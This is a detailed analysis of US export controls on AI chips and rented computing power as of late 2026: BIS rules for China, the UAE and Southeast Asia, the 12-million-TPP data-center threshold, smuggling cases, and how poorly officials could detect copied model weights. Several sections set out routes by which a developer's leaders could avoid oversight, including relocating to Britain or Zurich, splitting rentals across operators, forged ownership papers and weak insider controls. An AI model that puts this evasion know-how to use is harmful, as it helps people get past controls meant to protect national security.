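Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send 3A090 chips to China under a presumption of denial. It now decides case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. (Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its stored data, which largely determines how fast it can run a finished model.)

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Review for export to China |
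|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | about 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

An applicant has to certify that the exports will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity those customers need. A US laboratory must test the chips before they leave. For each product, the exporter may send China no more than half the number it has shipped to customers in the United States, so if Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to US customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China.

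The new policy covers only exports from the United States. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, so the seller has to bring it through the United States first. On the day the policy took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on such chips when they enter the country on their way to foreign customers. Baker McKenzie connects the two measures to Trump's promise in December 2025 to allow these sales in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips as imports.

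The policy treats Chinese companies in China better than their subsidiaries elsewhere. BIS will consider an application to send H200s to a company in Shanghai, but it will presume denial if the same company wants them for its office in Malaysia. This difference makes more sense as a way to know where the chips are than as a way to keep Chinese developers from gaining computing power, since smugglers have used companies in third countries to hide the real buyer.

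Under one of the conditions, if the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on them to a user the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. BIS can thus still restrict weights through chip licenses, and a private group that needs a license for its hardware could have to accept terms on what it does with its models. It can avoid this by choosing a country where the hardware needs no license.

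### Five new countries and the exemption for US companies

The November 2026 rule restored the 2023 list of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". After BIS tightened its controls on China, the four Southeast Asian countries had become some of the largest importers of advanced US chips, far out of proportion to their economies.

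BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government works with the agency on enforcement. Shipments already on their way when the rule came out had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

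No license is needed if the ultimate consignee (the company that finally receives the chips) or the end user has its headquarters in the United States, or has an ultimate parent there. Section 743.10 instead requires monthly reports of the shipments to BIS, which Morrison Foerster says must come from whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. If a US developer buys servers from Dell for its own data center in Malaysia, Dell would normally file the reports.

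Reporting is the only condition BIS names in its summary of the exemption, and BIS doesn't have to approve shipments in advance. A US developer could in principle send all of its chips to Malaysia this way. BIS would find out and could then stop further shipments with a private letter. Commerce designed the exemption for American companies that it expects to keep the chips out of Chinese hands, and it seems not to have considered that such a company might want to leave the US.

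The exemption applies only while the company stays American. If a developer's leaders found a new company in Singapore, it will need a license for every chip it receives there. They might try to avoid this by registering a parent company in Delaware and running everything from Singapore. That probably would not work, because the exemption depends on where the headquarters are, and registration alone does not make an office a headquarters.

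A developer could also ship the chips first and move its headquarters afterwards. Suppose its Malaysian subsidiary receives 10,000 chips under the exemption, and a year later the parent company moves from San Francisco to Zurich. The same subsidiary still uses the chips in Malaysia for the same work, so the developer could argue that this is not an in-country transfer and needs no license. BIS might answer that a foreign company now controls the chips. After the move, new shipments to Malaysia would clearly need a license. If the developer instead sold the chips to a new Swiss-owned company in Malaysia, the sale would change the user and also need a license.

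A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and a worse position in the US export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. These powers concern chips reaching China, but they also let Washington pressure a country that takes in an American developer against US wishes. It is unclear whether US companies would be exempt in a newly added country, because BIS describes the exemption as one for "these five countries".

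### What changed for the United Arab Emirates

Law firms disagree about whether the November rule also created a new license requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight lists the country as a new destination, along with the other five. Legal 500 says the rule kept the treatment the Emirates had received in July 2026.

The official texts support Legal 500. The Emirates was in group D:4, so chips going there had needed a license since 2023. In July 2026 BIS moved the country from D:4 to A:5. Under the usual test this would have ended the license requirement, but the Federal Register (2026) summary says the July rule "maintains license requirements for advanced computing items", with exceptions for some approved organizations. BIS's summary of the November rule lists only the five other countries as additions.

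Holland & Knight's reading probably comes from how BIS had to write the November rule. Once BIS repealed the worldwide requirement and went back to the country groups, an A:5 country would have been exempt unless the regulation named it separately. The wording on the Emirates may therefore be new, but buyers there needed a license both before and after November.

BIS now reviews license applications for the Emirates under a presumption of approval. No license is needed if the ultimate consignee and all the end users are on a list of approved organizations, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740. The list includes Emirati government agencies, two Emirati companies, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The two Emirati companies' approval expires on April 6, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*.

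Anthropic is not on the list, so it would need a license to send chips to its own data center in Abu Dhabi, while OpenAI would not. An unlisted company can ask BIS to add its Emirati subsidiary, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). BIS decides on Emirati applicants case by case, considering American security interests and the company's compliance record. This gives officials more influence over an American developer in Abu Dhabi than in Kuala Lumpur, where being American is enough to qualify.

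### Moving 10,000 chips to Britain, Malaysia and the Gulf

Suppose a developer headquartered in San Francisco wants to ship 10,000 B300 chips from Texas to its own data center abroad. The chips have a combined TPP of 540 million and could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months. The table assumes that no recipient has a Chinese parent, that the data center will not rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and that BIS has not sent the developer a letter.

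| Destination | License | Who decides | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | The developer | No special report |
| Malaysia | No, under the exemption for US companies | The developer | Monthly reports |
| United Arab Emirates, if the developer is on the approved list | No | The developer, after BIS has approved the company | No license application |
| United Arab Emirates, if it is not on the list | Yes | BIS, with a presumption of approval | A license application |
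| Saudi Arabia | Yes | BIS | A license application |

To send the chips to Britain, the developer only has to make the usual checks on the recipient and the use, and file the export declaration required for any valuable cargo leaving the United States. If it instead bought new chips and had them sent directly from Taiwan, it would not have to file a US declaration, and the US government might have no record of the shipment.

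Shipping the chips to Malaysia is almost as easy, as long as the developer remains American. Under the January 2025 rule, the same shipment would have used 68 percent of Malaysia's quota through 2027, unless the developer held one of the standing authorizations.

In the Gulf, the license rules depend on the country and the company. The exemption for US companies applies only to the five countries that BIS added in November, so it does not cover Saudi Arabia, which was already on the list. BIS can attach conditions to a license for Saudi Arabia, and for large projects these may follow from an agreement between the US and Saudi governments.

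Suppose the developer's leaders have left and founded a new company headquartered in the country where they want the chips. In Britain they can still buy 10,000 chips without asking BIS. In Malaysia they lose the exemption and need a license, which BIS may refuse. In the Emirates they also need a license, but BIS has said it will normally grant one. A group that wants to avoid the US government altogether would therefore choose Britain, Switzerland or another A:5 country, and the current chip rules would not stop it.

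BIS would have more time to react to a shipment of chips than to a transfer of weights. Nvidia sells B300 chips in racks of 72, so 10,000 of them fill 139 racks. These weigh close to 200 tonnes and need almost 20 megawatts of power, and the group would need months to find a site for them. If officials learned of the plan in that time, they could stop the delivery by sending a letter to Nvidia or the server maker. Once the chips were running in London, officials would need the British government's help to recover them, but they could still cut off the new chips the group would need to train its next model.

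## Renting computing power in foreign data centers

A group can rent chips in a data center without buying, shipping or installing any. It signs a contract, uploads its code and weights over the internet and pays for the time it uses. BIS hardly regulated this business until November 2026, when it issued a rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies.

### Why renting was not an export

A customer in Shanghai who rents a server in Malaysia receives the results of her calculations but no chips. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale.

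The advice became important when BIS restricted chip sales to China in 2022. A Chinese company that could no longer buy an H100 could still rent one abroad, and data centers in Southeast Asia bought large numbers of chips to serve such customers. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* quotes a comment in the October 2023 chip rule that renting might give China "computational access to their equivalent 'supercomputers'". BIS replied that it was concerned and was still considering how to regulate such rentals.

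Even after BIS's May 2025 warning about training models for Chinese companies, an ordinary commercial rental still needed no license.

### The new control on data centers

Section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since November 19, 2026, regulates the rental of computing power by controlling the chips that supply it. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the combined TPP of a group of chips) to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries and other sources count 22, but China is by far the most important customer for AI computing among them.

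The control covers 3A090 chips (except the high-bandwidth memory in paragraph c of that entry), 4A090 computers, related "z" equipment, and associated software and technology. A German company that builds servers around Nvidia chips cannot avoid the control by showing that the American share of the servers' value is small. No license exceptions apply, and BIS reviews license applications case by case.

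A data center can also come under the control long after its chips arrive. Suppose an operator in Oslo buys 5,000 H100s for Norwegian customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats this as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license even though the chips haven't moved. This applies even if someone else imported the chips, and WilmerHale notes that data centers run by American companies get no exemption. Suppliers that ship chips without a license must warn the recipient about the requirement.

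According to the National Law Review, the control does not cover data centers in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent 50,000 chips in Texas without triggering section 744.24, but a Norwegian operator would need a license to rent 1,000 to the same company. Now that the control on weights has been repealed, the company could usually also send a model it trained in Texas to Shanghai without a license.

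### What 12 million TPP can do

The National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Servers holding 758 H100s draw just under 1 megawatt before cooling. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

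At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a very large training run on 758 H100s would take:

10^26 ÷ (758 × 4 × 10^14) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years.

Without a license, a restricted company therefore cannot train a model of that size on chips it rents from one provider. The threshold does not prevent smaller runs. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and 757 H100s, just under the limit, could complete that many in about four months.

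The same chips can serve a finished model to many people. They fill 94 eight-chip servers. If each server produces 10,000 tokens a second, they produce 81 billion tokens a day. That is enough for about four million people who each use 20,000 tokens a day, or perhaps half as many in practice, since demand is lower at night.

BIS measures the limit in TPP rather than useful work, which makes it stricter for newer chips. A restricted company can rent 222 B300s without exceeding the limit, and these do about as much training as 555 H100s. It could do more training by renting H100s, because the limit allows 757 of them. For serving models, it would do better with H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s but more and faster memory.

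### Linked data centers

BIS adds up a customer's access across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the customer's chips among several buildings. Linked data centers are sites connected so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. The connection can be digital, so the sites need not be near each other. If an operator with linked sites in Finland and Spain gives a Chinese company access to 500 H100s at each, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the operator needs a license.

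The rule is less clear when an operator has several restricted customers. Suppose 20 unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one site. Each has access to 1.6 million TPP, but together they have 31.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds the rule unclear on whether the operator must add up the computing power rented by all the companies.

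A single restricted company might also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, giving it 7,000 chips without any site exceeding the threshold. Working as one cluster, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 14 months. They probably could not work as one cluster, because training on many chips requires very fast connections between them, and connecting the sites would let BIS argue that the company had linked them. The company could still run a finished model at all ten sites without connecting them.

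### What data centers must ask their customers

The license requirement depends on knowledge, which under the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it lacks such knowledge, a chip supplier must find out how the data center screens its customers, including whether the screening covers direct and indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS says the ownership check is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

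In its explanation of the rule, BIS extends the control to customers from unrestricted countries if they train models for a restricted company, help train them, or provide models to it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer therefore expects that data center operators will need information about their customers' customers and will have to change existing contracts to get it.

If a data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag. BIS then presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the matter before shipping. An operator that promises its customers complete secrecy may therefore be unable to buy more chips. A private group would have to disclose its owners to its data center, even if the group has no connection to China.

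But the checks cover the customer's ownership and business, not its model. None of the law firms describes a duty to ask how capable a model is, where its weights came from, or whether the customer had permission to copy them. A Norwegian operator could rent chips to former employees of an American developer without asking whose model they had uploaded. In the January 2025 rule, BIS warned cloud companies in the United States to ask some foreign customers whether they planned to export weights, but there was no longer a reason to ask once BIS repealed the control.

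Operators may choose to ask customers for more information. Katten recommends that operators require customers to declare what they will use the chips for, including training, and reserve the right to audit and suspend customers. Lenders may insist on similar terms, because a data center that loses a large customer to a license refusal may be unable to repay its debts. These questions would still be mainly about China.

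BIS had already tried customer checks on a smaller scale. Its January 2026 policy on chips for China requires a license applicant to certify that the recipient will screen customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

### Existing customers and recommendation systems

Data centers that already served restricted companies when the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue serving them. Applying by that date is not enough, and the rule does not require BIS to decide in time. An operator that applied in December could therefore have to suspend a customer in February while its application was pending.

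The requirement applies to data centers that provide a "significant" volume of computing power, but the rule does not define "significant." BIS probably means more than 12 million TPP. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) interprets the term that way, and WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to do the same.

Computing power is exempt if it is used only for a "commercial recommender system", meaning one that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. A Chinese shopping company could rent 2,000 H100s in Ireland to choose which shoes to show its customers, as long as the chip supplier reported the arrangement to BIS. The company would lose the exemption if it used the same chips to write product descriptions, because systems that generate text, images, software or other new content do not qualify.

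The exemption will be hard to police, since the same chips can switch between running recommender systems and training language models. Its legal status may also be uncertain. Katten points out that in its explanation of the rule, BIS says operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a license, which contradicts the regulation itself. The firm advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it.

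### BIS's claim that some rentals were already illegal

The 2023 headquarters test in section 744.23 applies to advanced chips sent "for an entity" that counts as a restricted company. Many companies took this to cover only shipments that such an entity bought or received. In November 2026 BIS said the phrase had always had a broader meaning. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now includes shipments to a data center where a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the total computing power.

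The two sections can give opposite results, because one depends on the amount of computing power and the other on the share:

| Data center | Rented to a Chinese company | Section 744.24 | Section 744.23, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 H100s | 300 H100s (75 percent, 4.7 million TPP) | No license | License |
| 100,000 H100s | 2,000 H100s (2 percent, 31.7 million TPP) | License | No license |

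BIS has a reasonable argument when a data center is built for one customer. If an operator in Malaysia orders 10,000 chips because a Chinese company has promised to rent all of them for five years, it is natural to say the operator bought them for that company. The words "for an entity" would add little if they covered only sales to the entity.

But the Bureau of Industry and Security's own statements make it hard to believe this was always the rule. The bureau added the "for an entity" test in October 2023, in the same document in which it said it was still considering how to regulate rented computing. It also left its 2009 advice in place. A company accused of breaking the older section could argue that it had no fair warning.

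BIS is nevertheless encouraging companies to report themselves if they broke the requirement as BIS now interprets it. Reporting may reduce a company's penalty, but it also tells BIS about shipments that may have been legal. Katten recommends consulting a lawyer first.

### An American group that rents 50,000 chips

Suppose a developer headquartered in San Francisco rents 50,000 H100s from a Norwegian company. These chips have an aggregate TPP of about 792 million, 66 times the threshold, and could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 58 days. The Norwegian company still needs no license, because BIS counts only the computing power that restricted companies receive. It would also need no license to rent the chips to a developer headquartered in Zurich, or to a new company that the American developer's leaders founded there.

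The group's own weights also need no license if they are EAR99 and no other rule restricts exporting them to Norway or the data center. Nobody has to tell BIS about the rental. The chip supplier must collect information on the Norwegian company's customer checks, but the group can start work if those checks find no link to a restricted company.

In Malaysia or one of the other four countries that BIS added in November, the data center may need a license to bring in the chips. The group could avoid this by renting chips that are already there, since a new tenant from an unrestricted country does not trigger section 744.24. (BIS might still ask whether the new tenant counts as a new end user under the separate license requirement for those countries.)

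The group has to be more careful about whom it sells to. If it lets a Shanghai bank use its model, it may be "providing" a model to a restricted company, and the Norwegian operator may need a license. That depends partly on how BIS counts the chips. Suppose Chinese companies account for 1 percent of the model's use. If the operator counts only that share, the total is 500 H100s, or 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If it has to count all 50,000 chips, a single Chinese customer could be enough to require a license. It is also unclear whether letting a company send prompts to a model counts as "providing" it. Commerce's order to Anthropic raised the same kind of question. The group can avoid these problems by refusing Chinese customers.

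BIS could still try to intervene by letter, since the new rule lets it tell a company that it needs a license for particular items. But according to the National Law Review (2026), BIS must find an unacceptable risk that someone will use the items in, or divert them to, a data center serving restricted companies. That would be difficult to show for a group without Chinese owners or customers, although BIS interpreted the risk of diversion very broadly in its order to Anthropic.

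The policy could become stricter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the President has commented on possible restrictions on American companies that run data centers abroad, but nobody knows yet whether a rule will follow. Depending on its wording, such a rule might not cover an American company that only rents computing power there.

### A new company with a hidden Chinese owner

Suppose a few researchers leave an American developer and found a company in Zurich. A fund in Luxembourg owns 60 percent of it, and a company headquartered in Hong Kong owns the fund. The researchers want to rent 2,000 H100s, which total 31.7 million TPP, in Sweden. Hong Kong counts as part of China, so the Zurich company's ultimate parent is restricted and the Swedish operator needs a license.

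If the operator asks only where the Zurich company is registered, it will miss this, so it has to trace the company's ownership through the Luxembourg fund. If the company refuses to say who is behind the fund, the operator cannot complete its checks, and its chip supplier will be presumed to know of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

A convincing lie is harder to deal with. If the Zurich company provides forged documents that name a Swiss family as the fund's owner, a careful operator may believe them. The operator would have a good defense, because the license requirement depends on what the operator knows. Once BIS found out, it could inform the operator, who would then need a license to continue. By then the company might have finished training its model and could take the weights elsewhere.

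If the Hong Kong company held only 30 percent of the Zurich company and the founders kept the rest, it would not normally be the ultimate parent, and the operator might need no license. But the customer checks have to cover any kind of ownership or control, and Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control without a majority of the shares. For example, BIS might treat the Zurich company as restricted if the Hong Kong company had the right to appoint most of its directors. An operator with plenty of other customers may simply turn the Zurich company down.

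### Whether BIS needs a new law

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Renting out a computer is none of these in the ordinary sense. According to WilmerHale, the new rule appears to expand BIS's authority under the act because it also regulates services that foreign companies provide abroad.

BIS answers that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", a phrase that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch. This argument is good when applied to new chip shipments. BIS has long refused exports because of what the buyer would do with the goods, and choosing customers is part of what a foreign data center does with its chips.

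BIS can also defend its control over later changes of use. A change in an item's end use alone can count as an in-country transfer, so BIS can argue that an operator makes such a transfer when it takes on a large Chinese customer. Critics could reply that this would let BIS regulate almost any service that a foreigner performs with a controlled American machine. Whether a court accepts BIS's argument may depend on how broadly the court interprets "end use".

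The 90-day requirement is the hardest part to defend. If a data center in Malaysia has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2024, nothing about the arrangement changed in November 2026. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition in the EAR the license would lift. Whether or not a court would uphold the requirement, BIS could still punish an operator that continued without a license by refusing it future chips. A lawsuit would also be difficult, because ECRA leaves companies few grounds to challenge export rules.

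The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the dispute. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, but it had not become law by November 18. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

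BIS had supported the bill, which suggests it may have doubted its own power, but it then issued the rule without waiting for the Senate.

The bill could matter more to a private group than section 744.24 does. It concerns access by foreign persons in general, so BIS could use it to write a rule for companies from friendly countries too. If an American developer's leaders founded a new company in Zurich, that company would be a foreign person, and BIS could require it to get a license before renting American-controlled chips in Norway.

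## Detection and enforcement: smuggled chips and copied weights

A license requirement stops people who are willing to ignore it only if officials find out in time or the likely punishment deters them. Officials are much more likely to notice chips than weights, as a comparison of two shipments from Texas to London shows.

| | 10,000 B300 chips | One copy of a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| Export declaration | Yes | None for a file sent over a network |
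| What is missing in Texas afterwards | 139 racks | Nothing |
| Electricity needed in London | About 20 megawatts | Almost none until someone runs the model |
| Who might notice | Suppliers, carriers, customs officers, the power company | The developer's security staff, a colleague |

Even so, smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to China.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National*, 2025). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) also gives more general reasons to expect smuggling. China has a long history of smuggling US technology,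 and American courts and regulators have rarely punished anyone for it. US chips are also faster and more plentiful than those Chinese companies can buy legally, and they have better software.

The most detailed later estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), runs through 2025. Its median is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

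Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing or been diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. Epoch assumed that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of all smuggling, but thought the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. It based this assumption partly on how often governments detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. The first estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

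For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by how many chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, with yearly sales of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of 700,000.

Both estimates rest on thin evidence. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the 282,000, and no court has established how many chips reached China in either case. Other researchers have published similar totals, but not independently. Epoch took much of its model of sellers from CNAS, and an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk built his total of 452,000 H100-equivalents on the CNAS figure for 2024.

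The low end of Epoch's range, 290,000 H100s, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in ten days if the chips worked as one cluster. But smuggled chips are usually spread among many buyers. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A company with 300 H100s would need about 26 years for the same run.

### Prosecutions of chip smugglers

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026).

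In the largest case, prosecutors in March charged three men linked to Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself. They say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* puts the value of the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone at $510 million or more.

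Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. According to the indictment, as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, he lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that were already in China. Liaw has not pleaded guilty, and Chang is a fugitive.

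On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a small computer company near Los Angeles. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the Department of Justice accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Prosecutors say he told manufacturers the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports did not need a license at the time. One order of 27 servers with H100 chips cost about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Lui is charged with conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, and no court has yet decided the case.

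Prison sentences can be far below the maximum. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese citizen to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

Investigators usually catch smugglers after the chips have left the country. They can still build a case because trade in heavy, expensive goods creates records. In the Lui case, for example, prosecutors have a purchase order, a packing list, bank records and emails. A developer that copies its own weights to its own server abroad has no supplier, carrier or buyer, so most of these records would not exist.

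### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed rents out computing power in Southeast Asia and was one of Nvidia's larger customers there. Journalists quoted by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips does not prove smuggling, since some could have been in storage or on their way to a data center.

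The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the two departments' joint statement announced no charges.

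A Malaysian subsidiary may have kept receiving large chip shipments for eight months after the inspection, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had allowed the shipments. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

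Singapore's police found too little evidence that anyone had made false declarations when buying servers. They warned Alice Huang for understating her role in Megaspeed, and the government barred her from returning while it continues to investigate the company and six people, according to NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026). Megaspeed denies exporting chips illegally. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*.

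Two years after the investigation began, the US government has not said publicly whether the missing chips exist or where they are, even though the manufacturer and local police have helped and chips are physical objects that can be counted.

### BIS's staff and its penalties

BIS is small for this work. As late as 2023, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress gave it $44 million more for 2026, raising its budget to about $235 million. It then began hiring agents and overseas officers. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS has asked for another $215 million for 2027, enough to more than double its enforcement team and add specialized engineers.

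The Export Control Reform Act provides for civil and criminal penalties:

- **Civil:** for each violation, BIS can impose a fine of $300,000 (which it adjusts for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. It does not have to prove intent. It can also ban a company from dealing in US exports.
- **Criminal:** for a willful violation, a court can impose up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

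The departments say monetary penalties have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but they have not published the figures behind the claim. A few large settlements, such as Applied Materials' $252 million, could explain much of the increase.

Fines based on the value of a transaction work better for chips than for weights. If a company unlawfully exports $100 million of servers, BIS can fine it $200 million. When a developer copies its own model to its own data center abroad, nobody pays anything, so BIS would first have to value the copy. The developer could argue that only the lower, fixed fine applies, an amount that would be trivial for a company worth billions.

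A ban on receiving US exports would do more harm to a private group that needs new chips. BIS can impose a temporary ban without warning to prevent an imminent violation. It can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US security or foreign policy interests, even if the company has broken no rule. Neither measure would remove a model already on the group's servers.

### Why customs officers would not find a copied model

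An exporter does not file a customs declaration when it sends model weights over a network. Border officers could search a traveler's drives for weights, but US officers do not routinely inspect what departing passengers carry, so they would need a tip about which traveler to stop. Even then, they could not easily identify the weights if the file were encrypted.

Stock checks don't help detect copied weights either. Nvidia could compare Megaspeed's purchases with the chips in Megaspeed's data centers because a chip cannot be in two places, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged on the developer's servers. Nobody outside the developer knows how many copies there should be, and developers routinely make new ones to serve more customers.

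Officials therefore depend on tips or on the developer's own logs, which can record who read the files and where the files went. The logs may be good evidence against an employee, but they are much less useful against the company's leaders, who decide what to log, who reads the logs and whether to call the government.

An informant might be officials' only way to learn that a developer's leaders plan to move abroad. A large move involves many people, including engineers, lawyers and whoever rents the data center. But employees might not report a legal transfer, and sending a copy of the weights to Zurich is usually legal unless BIS has already sent the developer a letter.

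### How well developers guard against their own staff

Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND defined five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and many insiders, and the fifth should stop the most capable governments. RAND thought no developer could yet reach the fifth level. To protect weights against insiders, RAND recommended keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and letting researchers use a model without being able to take the file.

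Anthropic adopted several such measures in May 2025. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. It designed these protections mainly against criminals and other attackers without a government's resources, and explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders from their scope. In February 2026 the company set a goal of keeping central records of its critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders. Outsiders have little information about how far Anthropic or its competitors have got with this.

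Insider theft can go unnoticed for more than a year. Starting in May 2022, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account. Google found out in December 2023, after he had founded a company in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding took documents rather than model weights, and developers have since tightened their security, so a similar theft might be discovered sooner today. But even faster detection could come too late, because a faction that wants to run a stolen model abroad needs only enough time to complete one copy.

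Two-person approval stops a lone engineer, but two executives can approve each other's request.

### Chip location checks

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check that exported AI chips have not gone to countries such as China. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

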